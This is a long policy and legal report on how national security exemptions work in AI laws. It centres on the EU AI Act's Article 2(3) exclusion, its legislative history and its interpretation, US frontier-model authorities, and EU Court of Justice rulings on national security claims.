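# National Security Exemptions in Civilian AI Laws

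## What a national security exemption does, and the claim to be tested

A national security exemption is a provision that excludes some military, defence, intelligence or security activity from a law's requirements. Such provisions are far older than artificial intelligence (AI), and most AI laws contain one. A company that sells face-recognition software to shops may have to test it, document it and warn the public about it, while an army that uses the same software to identify enemy officers usually has no duties under the same law.

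National security exemptions became newly relevant in 2026, when governments began to intervene against frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. If civilian AI law stops where national security begins, control would seem to pass to military and intelligence agencies once AI becomes important enough to state power. Whether this follows depends on what an exemption does in law.

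### Four ways to draw the line

Some exemptions depend on an AI system's purpose. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*. The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work.

An exemption by actor frees a particular agency, or part of one, from the rules. Just Security's essay *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* objected that the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and draft policy for government AI in effect exempted significant parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. This kind of exemption can cover work that few people would call military, such as scoring airline passengers for risk.

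US rules also exempt "national security systems," a statutory category of federal information systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. Because this exemption depends on the system rather than the agency, one agency may run some systems under the general AI rules and others outside them.

In the last form, the duties stay in place, but the government may withhold the information that a regulator, a court or the public would need to check compliance. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) gives two examples, both from welfare programs rather than intelligence services. Serbia's equality commissioner asked to see the algorithm behind the country's social benefits, and the government refused on national security grounds. In Spain, the civil society group Civio asked in 2018 for the source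 code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The government refused for the same reason, but the Supreme Court rejected that reason in 2025 and ordered access.

### An exemption is not a power

An exemption removes duties. It does not grant a legal power to act, meaning a positive authority to order, inspect, restrict or take over something. Suppose that a statute requires AI developers to report serious accidents and exempts the armed forces. The army then need not report its own accidents, but it would still need a power from some other law to enter a company's data centre, copy a model or stop a release.

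The United States has many such laws. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2024, reviews them in order of likely usefulness. Those near the top include the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president steer industry for national defence, and the Export Administration Regulations, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software and know-how abroad. The institute gave a short answer of "no" to whether the government could build a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models out of these laws.

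Each power has limits. The export rules generally do not cover software published without restriction, which includes most open-source code. Congress grants the Defense Production Act for fixed terms, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. No administration had used the Act's authority to allocate materials and facilities since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the Act's separate authority to prioritize government orders to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, but stopping a company from making something would be a very different use.

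Some of these powers belong to civilian departments. The Commerce Department runs the export controls and holds the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power by delegation from the president. In June 2026, Commerce used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). That power did not come from an exemption in a civilian AI law. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes US oversight of frontier models as generally relying on existing legal authorities and informal coordination, with little AI-specific law.

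### Why legislators write exemptions, and what critics fear

The preamble to the EU's AI Act explains why the Act exempts national security, military and defence uses. For national security, it gives the constitutional reason that the EU treaties leave the matter to the member states alone, and the practical reasons that security work has its own operational needs and national rules already govern it. For military and defence uses, it again cites the treaties, along with public international law, which the EU's legislators considered the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Secrecy is a further reason for exemptions in any country, because an adversary could learn from a public register of high-risk systems what a security service can see, and an outside audit would let more people know how a system fails.

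Some of these reasons apply only in certain jurisdictions or to certain uses. The division of competences is an argument for the EU, whose institutions have only the powers that the member states have given them. The US Congress legislates for both the armed forces and private companies, so an American exemption has to rest on secrecy, operational need or the existence of separate rules. The appeal to military law is also limited, because the law of armed conflict covers the choice of a target in war but does little for a traveller whom an algorithm has picked out at an airport.

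The main worry about exemptions concerns people like that traveller. Prabu and Wisniak call the EU's exclusion a "free pass", because a government that classifies a system as a national security tool can avoid transparency, oversight and safeguards for fundamental rights. An essay in Just Security similarly objected to the two-tiered arrangement in the United States, because exempt agencies would escape baseline duties to have their systems independently evaluated, test them in real conditions, reduce discrimination and offer people recourse. The essay also gave reason to doubt that agencies would do this without being required to. In 2017 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general faulted five pilot programmes that monitored social media for not measuring whether they worked.

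The critics worry about security agencies using AI to watch and sort people with too little supervision. The inference about control in a crisis is that the same agencies will restrain or take over private companies' AI. Evidence for the worry is not necessarily evidence for the inference, because an agency can be free to run its own algorithms and still have no authority over anyone else's.

### The claim, strong and weak

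In this report, AI is strategically decisive when its possession, loss or misuse could shift power between states or cause a national emergency. The strong claim is that the exemptions guarantee that security agencies (military, intelligence and internal security bodies), and not civilian regulators, will act once AI becomes strategically decisive. The weak claim is only that the exemptions make this outcome more likely.

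Nobody appears to defend the strong form in print. The writers who come nearest predict that the security state will take control, but they base this on what AI will be able to do. The essay *Control Plane* quotes one of the best known, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that once AI can design terrible bioweapons or run drone swarms, "the US national security state will be intimately involved". In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht makes a similar forecast from history. He argues that states have repeatedly absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, and that AI is easy to absorb because it depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. On either account, the security services would step in even if a country's AI law had no exemption, so the exemption would not be the cause of their involvement.

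The weak form has a more believable mechanism. Agencies that owe no duties under AI law can adopt the technology faster and out of public view, and may then be the only part of the state with any experience of it when an emergency comes. Leicht describes how such an advantage could reinforce itself. In this account, once the important facts about a model are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that nobody else has the insight or security standards to handle it. Much of this, though, results from secrecy law, which would apply equally if the AI statute had no exemption.

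The strong claim can be broken into three questions, which apply to any country's law and to any actual intervention:

1. Does strategic importance alone trigger the exemption?
2. Does the civilian regulator then lose its authority?
3. Does a security agency thereby gain the power and the capacity to act?

A guarantee needs a yes to all of them. The weak claim can survive on partial answers.

None of the four forms of exemption mentions importance, which gives some reason to doubt that a system's importance to national security is enough to trigger one. A chatbot that could help a stranger shut down a power grid matters a great deal to national security, yet it runs on private computers, and the company that makes it sells it to the public for ordinary work. Many AI systems are dual-use in this way, suited to both civilian and military purposes, and civilian rules still affect the firms that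 build them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, therefore urged those firms and national security offices in government to keep track of civil AI regulation.

A regulator may have no say over how an army uses a model and still have full authority over the company that sells the same model to everyone else. A national security exemption can also only take away authority that the regulator already has. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen other places that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identified were in binding law, and almost every body set up to evaluate models lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding duty of evaluation on a model's developer. A security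 agency that stepped in there would displace little civilian authority.

An agency can have formal power without capacity, or the reverse. Capacity means people who can test a model, computers to test it on, and access to the model itself. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has long surveyed industries that matter to defence, but according to the Institute for Law & AI in 2024, it had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. Officials can also get what they want without formal power. Leicht describes how, in the early months of American intervention in 2026, the administration let developers know that it wanted to be involved in security-relevant decisions, and they complied, partly for fear of something worse. Such influence can be considerable, but it depends on companies' willingness to cooperate, so it cannot be the basis for a guarantee.

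### Civilian regulation now, security control later

The claim matters because of a dispute about timing. Its key term is securitization, which comes from the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. As *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes their theory, an issue becomes securitized when someone persuades others that it poses an existential threat, that time is short, and that the usual political rules must be set aside. This can happen whether or not the threat is real.

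Some argue that civilian regulation now is the best protection against control by the security services later. The AI developer Anthropic made an early version of this argument in October 2024. Its *The case for targeted regulation* warned that delay could produce "knee-jerk regulation" and said governments had eighteen months to act. That period ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities prompted the American interventions. Anthropic warned about bad rules in general, but Leicht's spring 2025 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, applied the argument to the security services. He wrote that secrecy would shut out expert disagreement and democratic oversight, and that once a government had moved AI into the security sphere, it would find it very hard to move it back. At the time he thought this was avoidable, because private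 money was paying for progress and the politicians who cared most about AI opposed government intervention.

By the summer of 2026, Leicht believed security control was coming and had given up on avoiding it. He now wanted to keep civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators involved in it, a position he called "optimistic fatalism." This made him more impatient for legislation, and he was willing to accept a rougher bill if it came sooner. He argued that laws Congress passes in the middle of a scare tend to give the executive more power, citing the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and counterterrorism law that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

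Others in this camp have described what the civilian law should contain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. As Anthropic's chief executive, he runs one of the companies it would regulate. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei added that AI might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than an aeroplane and that stronger measures might then be necessary, so his proposal only partly settles how to regulate AI that is strategically decisive.

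Critics reply that exemptions remove this protection just when people need it. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, compared the AI Act with a list of geopolitical risks that included an AI arms race, and counted the exclusion of purely military systems among the law's gaps. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that regulation could make matters worse, because a civilian AI law would restrain harmless users but not governments, which it considers the dangerous ones. It cites the precedent of nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian use while they raced one another to build weapons.

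The reply is right about the state's own AI. A law that exempts the military will not slow a military race, however early the legislature passes it. But Leicht and Amodei are mostly concerned with the terms on which a government may restrict or take over private companies' AI. A civilian law can help there despite its exemption. It can make an emergency less likely by catching dangerous models before release, and it can give officials a milder remedy than seizure.

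Such a law does not by itself restrain the powers that a government already holds under other statutes. A legislature has to limit those directly, and the Center for American Progress has asked Congress to do so. Its proposal would allow the president to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override, "regardless of the authority used". Congress could enact this because the export-control and emergency statutes are its own. The EU's legislators were in a weaker position. Under its own terms, the AI Act "shall not, in any event, affect the competences of the Member States" in national security, so each member state keeps whatever emergency powers it had before the Act.

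## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act opens with the clause that protects member states' competences. The next two sentences exclude certain AI systems from the Act entirely. Much of the paragraph's practical meaning comes from Recital 24, in the Act's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack, so a rule that appears only in Recital 24 is easier to contest.

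### Three sentences on scope

Under the exclusion's opening sentence, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' national security competences, whatever "type of entity" a state entrusts with the work. A state that pays a contractor to run its wiretaps keeps the same freedom as one that uses its own intelligence service. Like any exemption, the exclusion creates no new powers, so a defence minister who wanted to seize a company's AI system would need authority under national law.

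The next sentence excludes AI systems by purpose. The Act does not apply "where and in so far" as someone places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, includes the definitions that apply throughout the Act. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free. Putting it into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or starting to use a system of one's own. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and does either of these things under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority.

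Because of the word "exclusively", a supplier cannot avoid the Act by finding one military customer. Under Recital 24, a system sold for defence and also for civilian or police work falls under the Act, and its provider must comply. Military and security bodies may still use the system freely, because under the recital the provider's duties do not affect them. Likewise, if an army buys and adapts a purely civilian product, its use is excluded, but the Act still covers the company's sales to the public.

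The phrase "where and in so far" limits the exclusion to a particular sale or use, so it does not transfer with the software to the next user. Under Recital 24, a military system falls within the Act once someone uses it for a civilian, humanitarian or police purpose, even temporarily.

This test does not depend on how powerful or important a system is. Even if several European armies depended on a commercial product, the Act would still cover it as long as its maker also offered it to civilians, and the maker would owe the same duties as before. The exclusion also covers only AI "systems", whereas the neighbouring exclusions for research cover both systems and models. This difference is relevant to general-purpose models.

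The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" appears here too, so the exclusion covers a private company that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service. It also means that an army is not exempt simply because it is an army. If it uses its drones' image-recognition software to look for flood victims, the purpose is humanitarian, and Recital 24 brings that use under the Act.

The Act normally applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when their systems' output is used in the Union, to prevent evasion by outsourcing. The last sentence of Article 2(3) exempts systems that never enter the EU if their output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry can therefore buy image analysis from an overseas company without bringing that company's software under the Act.

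### How national security entered the text

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a recital limited this to military uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. The exclusion did not mention national security. An intelligence service that bought an analysis tool would therefore have been regulated like any other user, except where the EU treaties placed its work outside the Act's scope.

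The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, added national security to the exclusion and deleted the link to foreign and security policy. Its stated reason was Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Slovenia then held the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation. Interior and justice ministers had discussed the draft law in July, and a workshop in September had covered its consequences for police and justice. In October the presidency asked national delegations for written comments, and eighteen replied.

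The presidency presented the addition as a clarification, although the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) also called it the main change to the Act's scope. The change was large because it removed a whole class of buyers and users from the draft's scope. Neither document names the governments that asked for it.

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reports that France defended the exclusion in meetings of the member states' ambassadors. It draws on more than 100 internal documents from those meetings, obtained by the journalists' group Investigate Europe. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The governments of Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden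 later backed France. The exclusion had already been in the Council's drafts for a year by the November meeting, so the minutes are little help in identifying who first thought of it.

Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the text of 18 November exempted military, defence and national security uses, as several member states had wanted. The Council of the European Union dates its formal negotiating position to 6 December 2022.

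Police forces lobbied as well. *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, a civil liberties group that monitors European policing, describes the European Clearing Board, an informal body of senior police officers whose AI group worked on the governments' position. According to one internal document, the group brought about "important changes" to the Council's text. The changes listed, such as looser rules on remote biometrics and on the publication of police systems, are exceptions within the Act. So is much of what Maggiore and colleagues report, including the permissions for police to use emotion recognition and some crime prediction. A police force that relies on one of these exceptions must still meet the Act's conditions, whereas uses excluded under Article 2(3) have no conditions to meet.

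The two subjects became linked in the negotiations with the European Parliament. Parliament wanted an outright ban on biometric surveillance, while governments called for a national security exemption, The Next Web (2023) reported. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) named the exceptions for law enforcement and national security as one of two issues that stalled the last month of talks. The final round began on 6 December 2023. Spain, which then held the presidency, wanted a deal before the European elections and before Hungary's turn to hold it. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, exhausted after a night of talks.

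Negotiators spent Friday 8 December on prohibited practices and national security and reached agreement shortly before midnight. Agence Europe called the result on security a victory for the Council. A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

The wording may still have changed after that night. eucrim's *Parliament and Council Reach Provisional Agreement on World's First AI Rules* summarized the deal as excluding systems used only for "military or defense purposes" and leaving national security competences with the member states. The final Act protects those competences and also lists national security as an excluded purpose. This is weak evidence of a late addition, since a short summary may have left the second mention out. The difference matters because a clause that protects only a government's competences leaves room to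 argue that a private company's sale is an ordinary commercial act, whereas the final wording expressly excludes the sale.

Another change narrowed the exclusion. The 2021 drafts excluded systems "developed or used" for the listed purposes, which could have permanently exempted a system because of its military origin. The adopted Act dropped "developed" and made the exclusion depend on each act of marketing, supply or use.

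The EU first amended the Act in July 2026, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the law's publication to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July. The amendment did not change Article 2(3). The adopted text from the Council of the European Union changes Article 2 only by replacing paragraphs 2 and 7 and adding a paragraph 13, all on other subjects. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy also shows paragraph 3 unchanged. The amendment did postpone the rules for high-risk systems and rewrite the duties of a system's first provider, and both changes affect what happens when a military system moves to civilian use.

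### How the Commission reads the exclusion

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* on 4 February 2025, two days after the Act's first prohibitions began to apply. The guidelines interpret those prohibitions and include a section on Article 2(3). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warned that its examples are indicative and that each case needs its own assessment.

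Most of the examples concern remote biometric identification software, which recognizes people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. A company that offers such a system for both law enforcement and national security is the provider of a dual-use system and must meet the Act's requirements. The Act excludes an intelligence agency's use of live identification to gather intelligence, including when the agency hires a private operator to do it. Both examples could involve the same product, in which case the company would answer to a regulator for the software, but the Act would not cover the agency's use of it.

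Under the Commission's approach, whether the Act covers police use of AI depends on the task. The Act defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security, the EU's term for serious but general dangers such as crime. The Act applies whenever a police force uses AI to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences, or to guard against such threats.

The Act also covers the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. The guidelines give no reason, but one follows from the treaty argument. Article 4(2) reserves national security to the member states, and these agencies belong to the Union.

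The guidelines also take their definition of national security from the case law of the Court of Justice, which limits how broadly governments can use the term. It covers the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism, but not road safety or the administration of justice. This resolves clear cases such as a city's speed cameras, which do not qualify as a national security system.

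Counter-terrorism is harder to classify because it can count as either national security or law enforcement. The Court's definition of national security includes preventing terrorist attacks, but the Act also regulates police use of live face recognition for that purpose. It allows this use as one of the few exceptions to a general ban, subject to an impact assessment and prior authorization from a court or an independent authority. If the government classed the same search by the same officers as national security, none of these safeguards would apply. The Commission stressed that a clear distinction is particularly important here, but its examples sort cases by purpose without explaining how to determine the purpose of a counter-terrorism operation.

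### One system, three users

Suppose a European company builds a video-analysis system for its country's army to protect bases and identify enemy fighters. The system searches footage from drones and fixed cameras, follows people from one camera to the next, and matches their faces against a list.

The Act does not apply while the company is developing and testing the software in its laboratory, because a separate exclusion covers research and testing before a system reaches the market or a user. Delivery to the army would ordinarily count as putting the system into service, but Article 2(3) excludes the system because its purpose is exclusively military, so neither the company nor the army has duties under the Act. The army must still respect the law of armed conflict, and the company must satisfy its defence contract. *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*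 (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who describes military procurement, certification and operational standards as "de facto mandatory".

Suppose an army lends a military AI system to the national border police for three months to find smugglers and check faces near a crossing. The Act applies to the borrowed copy, however short the loan, because the police are using it for law enforcement and border control. Under Recital 24, the border police must ensure that the system complies, unless it already does, and the Commission's guidelines add that compliance must be verified before the use begins. Because the software identifies people remotely, the Act classifies it as high-risk and sets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight.

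The border police are plainly the deployer. It is less clear whether they are also the provider, which has much heavier duties. Under Article 25, a user who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. A switch from the battlefield to the border fits that description well. One could also argue that the army is the provider, since the loan was the first supply of the system for any purpose that the Act covers. Recital 24 favours placing the burden on the police, who are using the system for its new purpose.

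As the new provider, the border police would need facts that only the company has: what data it used for training, how often the system makes mistakes, and with which people. The July 2026 amendment strengthened their position by requiring a system's initial provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the initial provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The company could also argue that it was never a "provider" under the Act, because the Act did not apply when it delivered the system to the army. The amendment does not address a first supply that was excluded from the Act, and much of the documentation may be classified anyway.

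The border police would also have to check the Act's prohibitions, which already apply. These forbid live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, except to find certain victims or missing people, to avert specific threats such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes. Statewatch points out that the ban covers only law enforcement, so an identity check purely for border control is not prohibited, although the system remains high-risk.

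The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for this kind of system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a loan made in December 2026 would fall under the Act a year before its main safeguards took effect.

If the army had lent the system to Frontex, the agency's activities would fall within the Act under the guidelines. For a national border force, the government could also claim the national security exclusion by saying that the cameras were there to detect saboteurs sent by a hostile state. The loan would be excluded if that were true and the cameras served no other purpose.

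Finally, the company offers the product to cities, and one buys it to watch its main square. The company has now placed the system on the market, so it is clearly a provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, it must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The city, as the deployer, is responsible for how it uses the cameras and may not run live face recognition for policing outside the narrow exceptions. It cannot avoid the rules by calling its first months a trial. In one of the Commission's examples, a municipality recruits volunteers to test face recognition in the streets during carnival, and the test must comply because it takes place in real-world conditions.

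According to the amendment's preamble, a transitional rule lets a company keep selling a high-risk system without new certification if it lawfully supplied at least one unit of the same design before a cut-off date. The preamble does not settle whether the unit delivered to the army could count as that first unit. The better argument is that it could not, since the grace period concerns systems on the Union market and the Act treats the military delivery as outside its scope. If a court decided otherwise, the company could sell the system to cities without any civilian body ever having assessed it.

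The army continues to use its own copy outside the Act. The civilian market supervision authority can demand the company's documents for the product that cities buy and can act against the city's use, but it has no authority over the army's use.

Critics doubt that an assessment at the point of sale can correct problems that arose during military development. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights network EDRi told Besliu that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data or what assumptions they built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX warned that systems trained on classified or operationally biased data may fail to meet civilian standards. In principle, a provider that cannot document its data should fail the assessment and lose the sale. This would protect the public only if the assessor is strict and the seller does not treat the system's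 military history as a substitute for evidence.

### Who decides, and who can check

Article 2(3) does not specify who decides whether the exclusion applies, or how. An agency does not have to apply for the exclusion, give reasons for it or record it anywhere, so whoever sells or uses the system makes the first judgement. Statewatch notes that high-risk systems used by police and migration agencies under the Act are at least recorded in a restricted section of an EU database, which the public cannot see. Excluded uses are not recorded there.

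National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act, but an authority that suspected abuse by an interior ministry would have to show that the Act applied before it could open a case. That depends on the purpose of the operation, and the ministry holds the evidence of that purpose. Statewatch also describes the data protection authorities that will supervise police and migration uses as underfunded and severely short of resources, so even undisputed cases may get little attention.

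A seller's claim is easier to check because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider puts in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a company claims that its product is exclusively for defence but advertises it to shopping centres in a brochure, a regulator can disprove the claim without seeing secret information.

Courts can review a government's claim of national security. The Commission's guidelines quote the Court of Justice as saying that a government is not exempt from EU law merely because it took a measure to protect national security. But someone has to bring a case first, and people singled out by a secret system seldom know it. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight mostly begins after the violation, and that public-sector AI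 often affects vulnerable people who are in no position to complain.

No EU institution tracks AI systems as they move between military and civilian use. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings with little data, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Besliu reports that companies involved in both projects also develop dual-use technology, and that nobody at EU level has the authority to track the results after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". Gambula attributed the gap to constitutional limits, since the member states have kept control of defence.

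### The critics' case and the governments' answer

The most detailed objection came while the Act was still being negotiated. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) that EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups endorsed, responded to the Slovenian draft. Its central argument is that the Act regulates products and does not dictate any government's security policy. On this view, the Act sets basic requirements that a system be accurate, robust and secure, and work as specified. Intelligence services need this as much as banks do, and ECNL argued that an exemption would put unreliable tools into the most sensitive settings.

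ECNL also argued that nobody can define in advance a technology that serves only national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that was nominally for national security. Governments allegedly used it for law enforcement too, and the abuses led to human rights violations around the world. ECNL added that developers will not build separate systems for drug investigations and bomb threats. Its main fear was therefore that systems banned by the Act could be reintroduced on national security grounds.

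The final wording addresses part of these concerns. Because the exclusion now depends on each sale or use, nobody has to classify a technology permanently. A tool like Pegasus, if it counted as an AI system, would come under the Act whenever police used it in an ordinary criminal case. The fear that banned practices will return is harder to dismiss, because Article 2(3) excludes national security uses from the whole Act, including its prohibitions. This exempts intelligence services from the ban on live face recognition as well as from the paperwork.

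ECNL also found "military purposes" unclear. For example, it is uncertain whether the term covers soldiers scanning faces in a crowd on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. ECNL wanted to limit the military exclusion to operations by military forces under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It opposed a blanket exemption for national security and asked for a case-by-case test of necessity and proportionality, without prejudice to EU law. The legislators did not adopt this. Recital 24 mentions humanitarian purposes as a reason for bringing a system into the Act, which helps clarify the position of relief work, but it does not mention peacekeeping.

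Statewatch, which focuses on the police, reads the exclusion as depending on the purpose for which AI is used rather than the agency using it, so police use of AI for national security falls outside the Act. Maggiore and colleagues go further and write that police with national security concerns could now "freely" aim AI surveillance at climate demonstrations. Statewatch replies that some governments may hope for this but that it may be more complicated in practice, and it expects the question to reach the Court of Justice.

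The caution seems justified. Keeping order at a protest is normally public security, which the Act covers, so a government invoking the national security exclusion would have to explain how the protesters threatened the foundations of the state. But the police could film the protest before the government gave that explanation.

Governments defend the exclusion with the reasons in Recital 24, mainly the treaty but also operational needs and the national rules that already govern security work. France did not respond to questions from Maggiore and colleagues, but its internal papers suggest what it meant by operational needs. In November 2023, it argued for an exception to the ban on sorting people by belief. It told the Council that it was "very important to preserve the possibility" of using a badge or other sign of religious or political conviction to search for someone who was involved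 in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

The treaty argument is strong when applied to what agencies do, but weaker when applied to what companies sell them. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, argue from the Court's case law that the treaty did not oblige the legislators to exempt AI for national security or defence. On that view, the breadth of Article 2(3) was a political choice. The choice has some merit, because requiring every surveillance tool to pass a civilian assessment would give outsiders detailed knowledge of what intelligence services can do and would in effect let EU law decide which tools they may buy. ECNL's comparison with ordinary product safety leaves out these drawbacks.

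Whether national rules fill the gap depends on the country. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer and a critic of governments' use of algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions will make little difference in practice because national and constitutional laws still protect fundamental rights. Constantino and van der Linden find some support for this in the Netherlands, where the Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017 requires the civilian service, the AIVD, to look after the quality of its data and the trustworthiness of its algorithms. They compare these duties with the AI Act's rules on human oversight and accuracy. They also ask what happens in states whose services have a record of questionable practices. The AI Act gives people there no common minimum to rely on, so if an intelligence analyst's software flags the wrong person, that person's chance of finding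 out and correcting the mistake depends on national law.

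## How the EU Court of Justice limits national security claims

Governments that defend the AI Act's exclusion rely mainly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. It requires the Union to respect each state's essential functions, including territorial integrity and law and order, and adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The treaty does not define national security or say how far this responsibility extends. Governments have often read the sentence to mean that EU law does not apply to national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it to mean that each government may choose its own security measures, but that any measure touching a field governed by EU law must comply with that law.

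The Court developed this reading on 6 October 2020, in two judgments about telephone and internet records.

### The 2020 data-retention judgments

Privacy International (C-623/17) began in June 2015, when the campaign group of that name challenged Britain's three main intelligence services, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, over their bulk datasets about people and their communications. Communications companies had to give the services traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. According to Privacy International's *CJEU Bulk Challenge*, the group relied on safeguards from a 2016 judgment, Tele2 Sverige and Watson, in which the Court forbade governments to make companies keep everyone's records. The British government answered that the earlier case concerned serious crime, whereas its scheme served national security and so lay outside EU law.

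The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged rules that made companies keep the same kinds of data and let intelligence services analyse them (C-511/18). Belgium's Constitutional Court referred a similar dispute.

Several governments repeated the British argument and cited Article 4(2), but the Court rejected it, as the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains. The Court was applying a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications, which excludes the state's own security activities. The directive still applies when a law orders a company to store data or pass them to an intelligence service, because the company is then processing the data. Under the judgments, it does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself and places no duty on a company. In that case, the state's own law and the European Convention on Human Rights set the limits.

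The governments did better on what they may order companies to do. The Court ruled that they may not order companies to transfer everyone's data to intelligence services, or to store it as a routine precaution. But a state that faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, which it can extend if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions bind the government, must be able to check that the threat exists. For serious crime and public security, a state may order companies to store this data only selectively, for example for certain groups of people or certain places. In the subtitle of *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, Tzanou and Karyda ask whether the result was one step forward and two steps back.

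One part of the French case concerned a practice close to AI. A 2015 law had allowed the intelligence services to run algorithms over communications metadata to find possible terrorists. The Court accepted automated analysis of all users' data, but only during the kind of serious threat that would justify storing everyone's records. It also required that the criteria be specific and reliable, that they not rest on sensitive traits alone, and that a person re-examine every match before the authorities acted. Prabu and Wisniak ask whether rulings about electronic communications can extend to AI systems. The French case largely answers this for software that searches communications data, but it gives less guidance on a drone's image recognition or a chatbot that helps an analyst write reports.

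### The line between national and public security

Because national security now justified greater intrusion than crime did, the Court had to define it. The term covers preventing and punishing activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten the population or the state, such as terrorism. In La Quadrature du Net, the Court distinguished such threats "by their nature and particular seriousness" from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones, to public security.

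Two 2022 judgments made the test stricter. In SpaceNet, as Prabu and Wisniak quote it, the Court required that "sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen" before a state could cite a threat to justify storing everyone's data. In the Garda Síochána case, it distinguished such a threat from the general and permanent risk of unrest or serious crime. An intercepted plan to disable a country's power grid next month could meet the standard, but the constant possibility of an attack on the grid would not.

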